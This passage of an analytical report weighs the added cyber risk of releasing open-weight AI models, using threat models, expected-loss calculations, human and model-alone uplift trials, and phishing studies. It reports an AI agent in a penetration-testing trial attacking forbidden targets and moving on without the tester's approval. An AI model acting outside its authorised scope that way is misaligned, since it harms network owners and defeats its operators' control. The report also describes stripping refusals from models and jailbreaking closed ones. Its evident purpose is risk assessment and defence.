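| The same repair, but a rival publishes an equally able open-weight model after six months | 36 |

A developer that justifies open release by pointing to Grok's current weaknesses is betting that xAI will not fix them, or that another open-weight model will soon make any fix irrelevant.

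Publishing an equally able open-weight model also makes fixing the closed model less useful. The fix prevents 8 attacks a month if no such open model is available, but none once there is one, because the attackers switch to it. Z.ai could argue that withholding GLM-5.3 would achieve little while Grok is easy to misuse, and xAI could argue that fixing Grok would achieve little while anyone can download GLM-5.3. Both would have a point, but the attacks would continue unless both companies acted. When The Next Web reported SaferAI's results, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones.

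## Threat models and calculations of added risk

The hypothetical cases so far depend on guesses about how often providers block attackers and how soon they fix their safeguards. A threat model makes such guesses explicit by setting out who the attackers are, what resources they have, whom they target and which steps they must complete. Some researchers use a threat model to judge the added risk in words, while others assign a number to each step and calculate the expected losses.

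### Six steps for judging an open release

Kapoor and colleagues proposed the best-known method in February 2024. It asks an analyst to work through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
2. Establish the existing risk, which is the harm that already occurs without open-weight models.
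3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters, for example) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model may only duplicate what attackers can already do, or existing defences may stop the extra attacks.
5. Judge how hard the new risk would be to defend against, given that defenders can adapt and may use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, each on a different harm, against these steps and found gaps in six. A study of spear-phishing described how low-skilled criminals could use a language model to write personalised emails, but it did not examine whether the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. A study of cyberattacks discussed malicious software but did not identify who would use it or compare open-weight models with web searches and jailbroken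 closed models. A study with such gaps can still be correct, but it cannot show on its own that open release increases harm.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through the steps for two harms. For automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find flaws in other software, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free testing kits such as Metasploit. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open-weight models. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the same flaw in a sample of code, and a closed provider would have had trouble telling an attacker's request from an honest programmer's. Defenders could also use these tools, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

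The second harm was non-consensual intimate imagery. They found considerable marginal risk there because open-weight image models had already led to incidents and good defences were hard to find.

The two verdicts show why a single answer for "open models" would be misleading. Even "cybersecurity" is too broad a category, since Kapoor and colleagues point out that malware creation needs its own analysis. They also warn that the method cannot settle whether to release a model. It has no step for weighing risks against benefits and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

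### Premises that later models have changed

The judgment that added risk is low applied to finding flaws. Mythos and GLM-5.3 can also build exploits for those flaws, which a fuzzer can't. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, and an expert must then work out whether an attacker could use it. The older tools are therefore now a much poorer substitute for the newest models.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) also noted in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a report on a human trial, that the first real-world cases of misuse had appeared. This weakens the 2024 premise but does not overturn it, because a case involving a closed model provides little evidence about open weights.

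Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. In 2026 the vetted programmes gave some defenders that advantage for only a few months, until GLM-5.3's weights came out. Their further assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence is now disputed. Some closed models have also become harder to misuse, which raises the marginal risk of an open release.

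The 2024 conclusion is therefore poor evidence about the marginal risk of a model like GLM-5.3. That risk may still be low, but assessing it requires repeating the six steps with current evidence.

### Attack stages and bottlenecks

Specifying a threat requires listing what the attacker has to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that AI companies often take these lists from established security frameworks. One is the Cyber Kill Chain, a fixed sequence of attack stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Another is MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues 14 "tactics", or attacker aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines, and the specific techniques for achieving each one. Attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or change their order, so ATT&CK suits a wider range of attacks than a fixed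 sequence does.

The forum suggests that companies look for bottlenecks in these lists and focus their safeguards there. OpenAI uses the same idea in its danger threshold, rating a model "High" for cyber ability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating certain kinds of attack.

As in the earlier fraud example, speeding up one step may do little to shorten the whole attack. Suppose an attack takes 40 days, 10 of them spent writing an exploit, and a new model cuts those 10 days to 1. The attack now takes 31 days, which is only about 1.3 times faster. Even if writing the exploit took no time, the attack would still take 30 days, and the speedup would still be about 1.3.

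The gain can be larger for an organised gang. Such a gang might have one exploit writer and six teams that each do the other 30 days of work on an attack. The writer finishes an exploit every 10 days, which keeps only three teams busy, so the gang completes one attack every 10 days. With the new model, the writer finishes an exploit every day and all six teams can work, which doubles the rate to one attack every 5 days, though each attack still takes 31 days from start to finish. Writing exploits even faster would not raise the rate further unless the gang also recruited more teams or automated their work.

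Both calculations assume that the attacker could write an exploit without the model. For someone who could not, the model turns an impossible attack into one that takes 31 days, and a speed-up factor cannot measure that change. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI is that it could drastically reduce the cost of some attack stages and so change the economics of attacking. Measuring that danger requires estimating how many people attack and how often, as well as how fast they work.

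### From attacks to expected losses

A common way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × success rate × loss per success

In an invented case, 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000.

| Case | Actors | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly harm |
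|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 100 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Higher success rate | 100 | 10 | 3% | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Higher success rate and twice as many capable actors | 200 | 10 | 3% | $50,000 | $3 million |

Neither change is large by itself, but together they triple the harm. The last row also assumes the newcomers are as active and skilled as the established criminals. If they made only 5 attempts each and succeeded 1% of the time, they would add $250,000, for a total of $1.75 million. Much of the disagreement about novices is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

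Converting a percentage increase in cybercrime losses into dollars requires a figure for current losses. The research organisation GovAI tried to estimate this in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, as a baseline for deciding how large an AI-driven increase should trigger safeguards, with 10% as one possibility. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 10% increase would add tens of billions.

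### A model of nine kinds of attack

That report, led by SaferAI and published in December 2025, is among the first systematic attempts to apply such a formula to AI-assisted cybercrime. Henry Papadatos, the critic of open release quoted earlier, co-wrote it. The report models nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. At the lower end, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments. Other scenarios cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock services offline, and ransomware against small and large companies. In two more, state-level attackers sabotage small and large power networks, and in the last they steal weapons designs.

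For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline in which attackers had no AI or gained nothing from it. They drew on data from government agencies, police and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a specialist reviewed the figures. They then chose the ATT&CK tactics essential to the attack. For ransomware against a small company, the estimates were roughly as follows.

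| Tactic | What the attackers must do | Success without AI | Most likely success with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Execution | Run their own code there | 50% | 61% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | 70% | 76% |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out | 80% | Left at baseline |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | 65% | 70% |
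| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% | Left at baseline |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with the infected machines | 90% | Left at baseline |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 90% | Left at baseline |
| Impact | Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 82% |

The attackers must succeed at every step, so the baseline chances multiply to about 6.4%. The researchers assumed that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and that each success causes a loss of about $0.8 million, which gives expected harm of $102 million a year. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the loss per success, and ransom adds $165,000 because they assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. As a rough check, they calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned at this rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024.

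The researchers modeled AI's effect with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from an AI system's score on a test of hacking ability to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the loss. If either of two methods would complete a step, the network combines their chances. Independent methods that work 40% and 50% of the time give the attacker a 70% chance, since both fail only 30% of the time. A computer then draws a value for every quantity, multiplies them and repeats the process 100,000 times to produce a range of losses.

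The scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. No data directly connect a score on either test with success in crime, so the researchers asked security experts to estimate the connection. They typically asked an expert to assume that an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker would be to complete a particular step with its help. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them.

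Collecting human estimates for the small-company scenario alone took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts. When they compared the two methods on the small-company scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

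### What the calculations found

AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI would help criminals research their targets and write personalised emails. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios. The number of attempts was never the main factor, because the simulated experts expected criminals to hold back for fear of the police or lack of infrastructure.

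Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the researchers noticed that Claude's ranges were narrower than the baseline's. This removed some of the highest values and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall came from the method.

The simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses from ransomware attacks on small companies. "Saturated" means a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both tests.

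| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not comparable to the no-AI figure of $102 million, because the no-AI figure comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely value in a very lopsided distribution. The researchers instead compare averages, which are higher because of the small chance of enormous losses. The nine human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Because these estimates differ so much, the dollar figures are of little use for a release decision, and the researchers advise against using them that way.

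Some experts doubted that AI would lead to many new ransomware gangs, because the hardest barriers are not technical. LockBit, once the leading supplier of ransomware to other criminals, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to pay a gang with a reputation for credible threats. Other experts replied that newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining an established operation. Several thought AI would make little difference to whether victims pay, which depends largely on company policy and may involve professional negotiators.

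The bottlenecks also shift as AI improves. Getting into the network was the second most common point of failure both without AI and with late-2025 AI. With saturated AI it mattered less, and gaining administrator rights and moving between machines were harder by comparison. If a company protects only today's bottleneck, attackers may soon be failing at a different step.

Two omissions could matter more than any single estimate. The calculations assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve, which probably overstates the harm wherever defenders also adopt AI. SaferAI had also not yet checked the results against real incidents.

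One reader of SaferAI's account doubted that splitting the problem into parts helps at all. The reader argued that if experts can examine a new model, asking them directly how much damage it will do should give a better answer than asking about dozens of steps and multiplying. The reader also argued that we can learn little from test scores about the likely effects of a model like Mythos Preview, and that the number of attacks could rise sharply once a type of attack becomes very profitable. The last point is strong because the factors in the formula affect one another. A higher success rate makes an attack more profitable, which attracts more attackers.

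SaferAI bases its case for the detailed approach on the history of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic calculation of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. A direct forecast of total damage might be more accurate, but it would give critics much less to check. Analysts could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate where they differ.

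### Separating open weights from AI in general

None of these figures measures the effect of publishing a model's weights. The calculations use a world without useful AI as the baseline and assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Similarly, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines the "marginal risk" of AI at each step of an attack by comparing AI with traditional attack methods, not open-weight models with closed ones.

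SaferAI's researchers suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left this factor out because people could still jailbreak even the leading closed models. To isolate the effect of open weights, an analyst would need to estimate that probability twice, once with the release and once without it.

In the invented case above, harm was $1 million without the new model's help and $3 million with it. Suppose that publishing the weights would give every attacker that help. If 80% of them could have got equivalent help anyway, from closed models or older open-weight ones, expected harm without the release would already be $2.6 million, and publication would add $0.4 million. If only 20% could, expected harm without the release would be $1.4 million, and publication would add $1.6 million. AI adds $2 million in both cases once the weights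 are public, but the release accounts for four times as much of that in the second case.

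## Experiments that measure uplift

SaferAI's researchers had to ask experts how much AI helps an attacker at each step, because few experiments had measured it. Such experiments take three main forms. In a human trial, people attempt attack tasks with and without AI, which measures uplift directly. In a model-alone test, an AI system attempts the tasks by itself, which measures only its raw capability. In a worst-case test, researchers first retrain a model to be as dangerous as they can make it, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

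### Trials with people

Meta ran an early human trial on Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model it published in July 2024. The company measured uplift against existing technologies such as web search, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that 62 Meta employees took part, half of them experts in attacking networks and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack from the training site Hack The Box, using search engines but no language model, and then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3's help. The researchers counted the phases each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges.

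| Group | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Time per phase with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | About 9 minutes less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | Under 2 minutes less |

The differences in success were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, though the trial could have detected only a large effect. No novice finished every phase in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal, but they listed several weaknesses in the trial. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice may have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was. It may also have looked less useful than it was, because some people were late for meetings by the second hour and others let the model finish long answers for the observers' sake. Joshua Saxe, a co-author, later wrote the 2026 article that calls GLM-5.2 a security emergency.

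AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps people below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, who ranged from novices to technical people with some background in security. Half could use AI, and the rest worked without it as a control group. The models, all closed, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Together they formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from first step to last.

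On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. The speed figures also exclude everyone who failed, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed and make the benefit look smaller than it was.

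Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give beginners the basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every step. Safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more follow-up requests. An equally able open-weight model without its refusal training would not have caused these delays, so the trial may understate how much such a model would help.

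A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a large effect. In a hypothetical trial, 15 of 40 novices with AI complete an attack, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, close to RAND's figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +37 points, so AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the success rate. The researchers would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 17.5 points. More participants would not have helped with RAND's harder chains, though, because when almost everyone fails, comparing success rates cannot distinguish a useless tool from one that gets people halfway.

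### How quickly the result aged

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, some of the same researchers reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that newer AI could do the tasks without a skilled user. They gave the challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and work through many steps without waiting for a person. This setup solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The people in the original trial had eight hours and used their models as chatbots.

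Both the models and how they were used changed between the two experiments, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. It does show that the trial's reassuring result was out of date by the time it was published, though it was still correct for chatbots of mid-2025.

A human trial published in November 2026 found a large effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, which had a public-facing zone and three internal ones. The AI group used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code. The researchers also had the same model attempt the attack once by itself.

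| Result | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of verified findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | None |
| Attempts on forbidden targets | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | 73 attempts |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen in about one in 2,500 experiments like this one. Forty people were enough because the effect was large, the pairing removed much of the variation in skill, and a score contains more information than a pass or fail. The AI cost roughly $7.50 a person, about 5% of each participant's fee.

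The testers with AI also attacked forbidden targets far more often, sometimes because the model moved on to a new part of the network without the tester's approval. This is a serious fault in a professional tool. Criminals are already attacking without permission, so it would matter to them only if the extra activity set off an alarm.

Yu and colleagues studied more experienced participants than RAND did and used a newer model that worked as an agent. They chose the model partly because it would help with authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Any of these differences could explain the larger effect. Their trial also used a single network, so the size of the gain might differ on others.

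### Whether novices or experts gain more

In Meta's and RAND's trials, novices appeared to gain more than people with more skill, although neither trial could establish this. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges, suggested the opposite. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less-skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents took part.

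The contest had far more participants than any of the trials, but nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI. Teams that enter as AI users may differ from the others in skill, equipment or enthusiasm, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

Still, both patterns could plausibly be real. A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, which beginners lack and experts already have. An agent does the work itself, but the user has to judge when it is on the wrong track. Yu and colleagues describe one tester who told the model to explore further after it reported that it had run out of options, and the model then reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. If better agents need less correction, as Sperisen and colleagues' results suggest, inexperience may be less of a disadvantage for beginners.

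AI does not yet help everyone equally. The highest individual score in Yu and colleagues' trial came from someone working without AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Hack The Box benchmarks in which teams with AI were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps the most skilled attackers, who may gain less than others but can do more damage with what they gain.

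### Testing a model alone

Model-alone tests are cheap, and researchers can repeat them as soon as a new model appears. Researchers can also give a new open-weight model and its predecessors the same tasks under the same conditions, which is hard to do with people. The tests' main weakness is that the result depends on how well the testers set up the model.

Wan and colleagues had two versions of Llama 3 attempt a simulated ransomware attack 85 times. The models were good at listing the services on the network, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. The researchers did not try advanced prompting methods, and they warned that attackers who put more work into prompts, extra training or supporting software might do better. AISI found that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, performed better with more computing resources, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented”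 attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The results of such tests are therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do.

A success is firmer evidence of ability, but it can overstate the danger if the target has no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders. This would make the tests more realistic but much more expensive, and the defenders' skill would affect the results. They also saw one model build on progress another model had made on the same target. A tester who doesn't reset the target could credit the second model with the first one's work.

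Even a well-run test of this kind can give a misleading picture of what a model can do when a person directs it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model alone scored higher than the average tester with AI but found nothing inside the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone, while several testers directed their models elsewhere. Judging the model only by its score would have overrated it as an independent attacker, and judging it only by its failure to get inside would have missed how much it helped people who knew when to change course.

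### A model retrained for attack

Malicious retraining can make an open-weight model more dangerous than the published version, so testing only the published version can understate the risk. Tse and colleagues therefore think developers should have to test a maliciously retrained version before they release the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b and published the results in August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with AI expertise who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the cyber version on hacking-competition challenges, then tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of the training and on five simulated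 networks.

The retrained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. All the models, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability raised scores by no more than four percentage points.

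Repeated attempts could raise the score, but only slowly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that while searching source code in private, but so many tries on a live network would probably attract attention.

Removing gpt-oss's refusals did not change its cyber results because it had never refused those tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These faults had little to do with hacking knowledge, and training on hacking challenges did little to fix them.

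The researchers were interested in "differential harm", which they defined as the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They judged it by test scores alone, although they acknowledged that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or retrain. They concluded that the marginal risk was small.

That conclusion has better support in biology than in cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models that they had not retrained. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous, so finding only a small difference was reassuring. For cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3, using the ordinary public version because it refused just 0.7% of the time.

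The o3 comparison suggests that gpt-oss would add little for an attacker willing to use a closed service. It doesn't cover an attacker who wants to hide the work from a provider. That attacker's alternative was an older open-weight model, and the cyber tests included none. The case for a small cyber risk therefore depends mainly on gpt-oss's poor performance on these tasks, not on a measured difference from the open-weight models of the time.

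In August 2025 that was a reasonable basis for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about later models. If every model scores zero, the test can't show which is more dangerous, or how close any of them is to succeeding. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A model without the general faults of gpt-oss might also gain much more from retraining. The researchers warned that if progress continued, even small open models could reach the level that OpenAI rates as "High" risk.

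### A trial of the right comparison

Most of these experiments compare AI with no AI, so they cannot isolate what a new open-weight release adds.

| Experiment | AI tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3 405B | Search engines |
| RAND, 2025–26 | Five closed models | No AI |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as an agent | No AI |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, 2025 | Retrained gpt-oss, working alone | o3, working alone |

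Meta's comparison made sense when the main alternative was a search engine, but an attacker in late 2026 who cannot get the newest open-weight model can use GLM-5.3. A trial that measured marginal uplift would give its control group everything attackers already have: the web, standard hacking tools, closed models with their usual safeguards, and older open-weight models with their refusal training removed. The other group would also get the new model, modified as an attacker would modify it. The difference between the groups' results would be the uplift from the release. It would also be useful to know if people in the second group ignored the new model because the old ones were good enough.

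A third group without AI would show the total uplift. The researchers would have to do all the work on an isolated network and keep the modified models secure.

A biology trial from 2025 has some of these features. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 153 novices who spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The control group had the internet, and the AI group used leading models with their safety classifiers switched off, so refusals were less likely to mask the models' abilities. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which stopped them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. They found no significant difference, with 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completing the core tasks.

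However, the choice of task can change the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI scored about four times as high as the control group on one computer-based test. A cyber trial should therefore include several tasks, some of them easy enough for the control group to complete at least occasionally. It should also record how often defenders notice the attack, and include enough novices and experts to analyse each group separately.

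Those numbers could be very large. In the invented trial above, detecting a rise from 8 successes in 40 to 15 in 40 took about 100 people per group. If the 15 in 40 came from people using existing models, and a new open-weight model raised this to 18 in 40, detecting the difference would take about 670 people per group. Researchers could use fewer people by pairing similar participants and scoring partial progress, as Yu and colleagues did. They could also have each person work both with and without the new model, in a random order to avoid Meta's problem with practice.

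The other difficulty is that models improve before a trial's results are published. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and the results were published nine months later. At AISI's estimated rate, task length would nearly quadruple in that time. Researchers could save time by recruiting participants and building the network before a release, and by using model-alone tests to decide which releases to study in a full trial.

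Researchers can also reuse the records of an old trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conversations from the 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model gave better answers. This kind of check can quickly show that a reassuring result needs retesting, although it can't establish whether novices would have succeeded with the better advice.

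## Phishing

In a phishing attack, the attacker researches the target, writes a message, gets it past spam filters, answers any replies and turns the result into money. Language models can do the research, the writing and the replies much faster than people. They help less with delivery, which depends on email accounts and web addresses that filters have not yet blocked, and little with moving stolen money.

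### Trials that counted clicks

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people from in and around universities into four groups of about 25 and sent them simulated phishing emails. The participants thought they had signed up for targeted marketing.

| Type of email | People who clicked the link |
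|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until it passed email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI emails came from closed models. GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. GPT-4o's research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The tool could also use the open-weight Llama 3.1, but the researchers sent no emails written by Llama.

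*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report with the same two click rates, up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. That comparison leaves out the human experts; AI got no more clicks than they did, though it saved a lot of time. The groups were also small, with about 25 people each, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 35% and 71%.

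A much larger trial also found little difference between AI and human writers. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos et al., 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a US university. GPT-4 (a closed model) and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. About 12.2% of recipients clicked the link in GPT-4's emails, and 5.4% went on to enter data. For the professional's emails, the figures were 10.9% and 4.8%.

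The email's topic affected click rates far more than its author did. Roughly 21% of employees clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, but fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer, regardless of who wrote it. GPT-4 did clearly better only with an email about an upcoming solar eclipse (10.3% against 6.7%). Each author wrote only one email per topic, so this difference may only mean that one draft was better. The emails bypassed the university's filters, so the trial did not test whether the filters would have blocked them.

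Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least once. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people but does not measure how much AI adds. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91, and DeepSeek's got none out of 40. Both companies publish open-weight models, but the trial produced too few clicks to rank the models or to compare open with closed ones.

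Research from 2026 has relied more on what people say about emails than on what they do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails based on public social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails. Personal detail seemed to help. It was weak in seven of the ten AI emails that people found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey that varied the amount of workplace detail and asked people whether they would open the link. Neither method shows what the same people would do when busy. Chen and colleagues warn that convincing text does not prove that phishing works, because few studies measure clicks, disclosures or payments.

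### The saving per message

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the AI's work by hand for four targets. Researching each person took about 23 minutes, and writing the email took 10. With AI doing the work and a person checking it, the time fell to under 3 minutes. Most of the time saved was therefore in research, which a generic phishing email doesn't need. The fully automated version cost about 4 cents in AI fees.

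They also estimated what the saving is worth to a criminal. The expected profit from an email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to a payment, times the size of the payment, minus the cost. In their middle case, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment of $136. An AI email brings in $1.72 on average and costs 63 cents, mostly for a minute of human time at US wages, which leaves a profit of $1.09. An expert's email brings in about the same but takes half an hour, so it loses more than $15.

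The 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The calculation also counts half an hour of work for every expert email, although in the experiment the experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group. If the half hour is spread over 25 recipients, the expert email makes a profit of about $1.03, nearly as much as the AI one. AI has a large cost advantage only when every target needs a different message.

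Criminals can often send the same message to many people. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), which draws on 102,054 scam reports, describes how scammers reuse a story that works, with small changes for new victims and regions. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports that texts about unpaid road tolls have targeted millions of Americans. If a hired writer spends half an hour on a message that goes to 1,000 people, the writing costs less than 2 cents a person at average US wages.

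Criminals can buy much of what they need for phishing. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that ready-made phishing kits had already made such attacks much easier for unskilled people. The news site DIGIT reports that specialised groups sell phishing software and personal data to scammers. For mass phishing, AI therefore has to improve on methods that are already very cheap.

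### Whether the writing can still improve

New open-weight models may add little to phishing because older models already write well enough. GPT-4 matched a professional in early 2024, and *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports that open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on a general leaderboard. Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the computing needed for several kinds of fraud using models with under 30 billion parameters, and found that nearly all of these frauds, including spear-phishing, could be run on consumer hardware.

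This evidence is indirect. A general leaderboard does not measure phishing, and Puri measured computing needs without testing whether the messages would fool anyone. One study in Chen and colleagues' review found that commercial models generally wrote more persuasive phishing than open-weight ones, whose quality varied more. A model that wrote better than any person could also catch more people than one that only matches a human writer, since nearly nine in ten employees in the university trial did not click.

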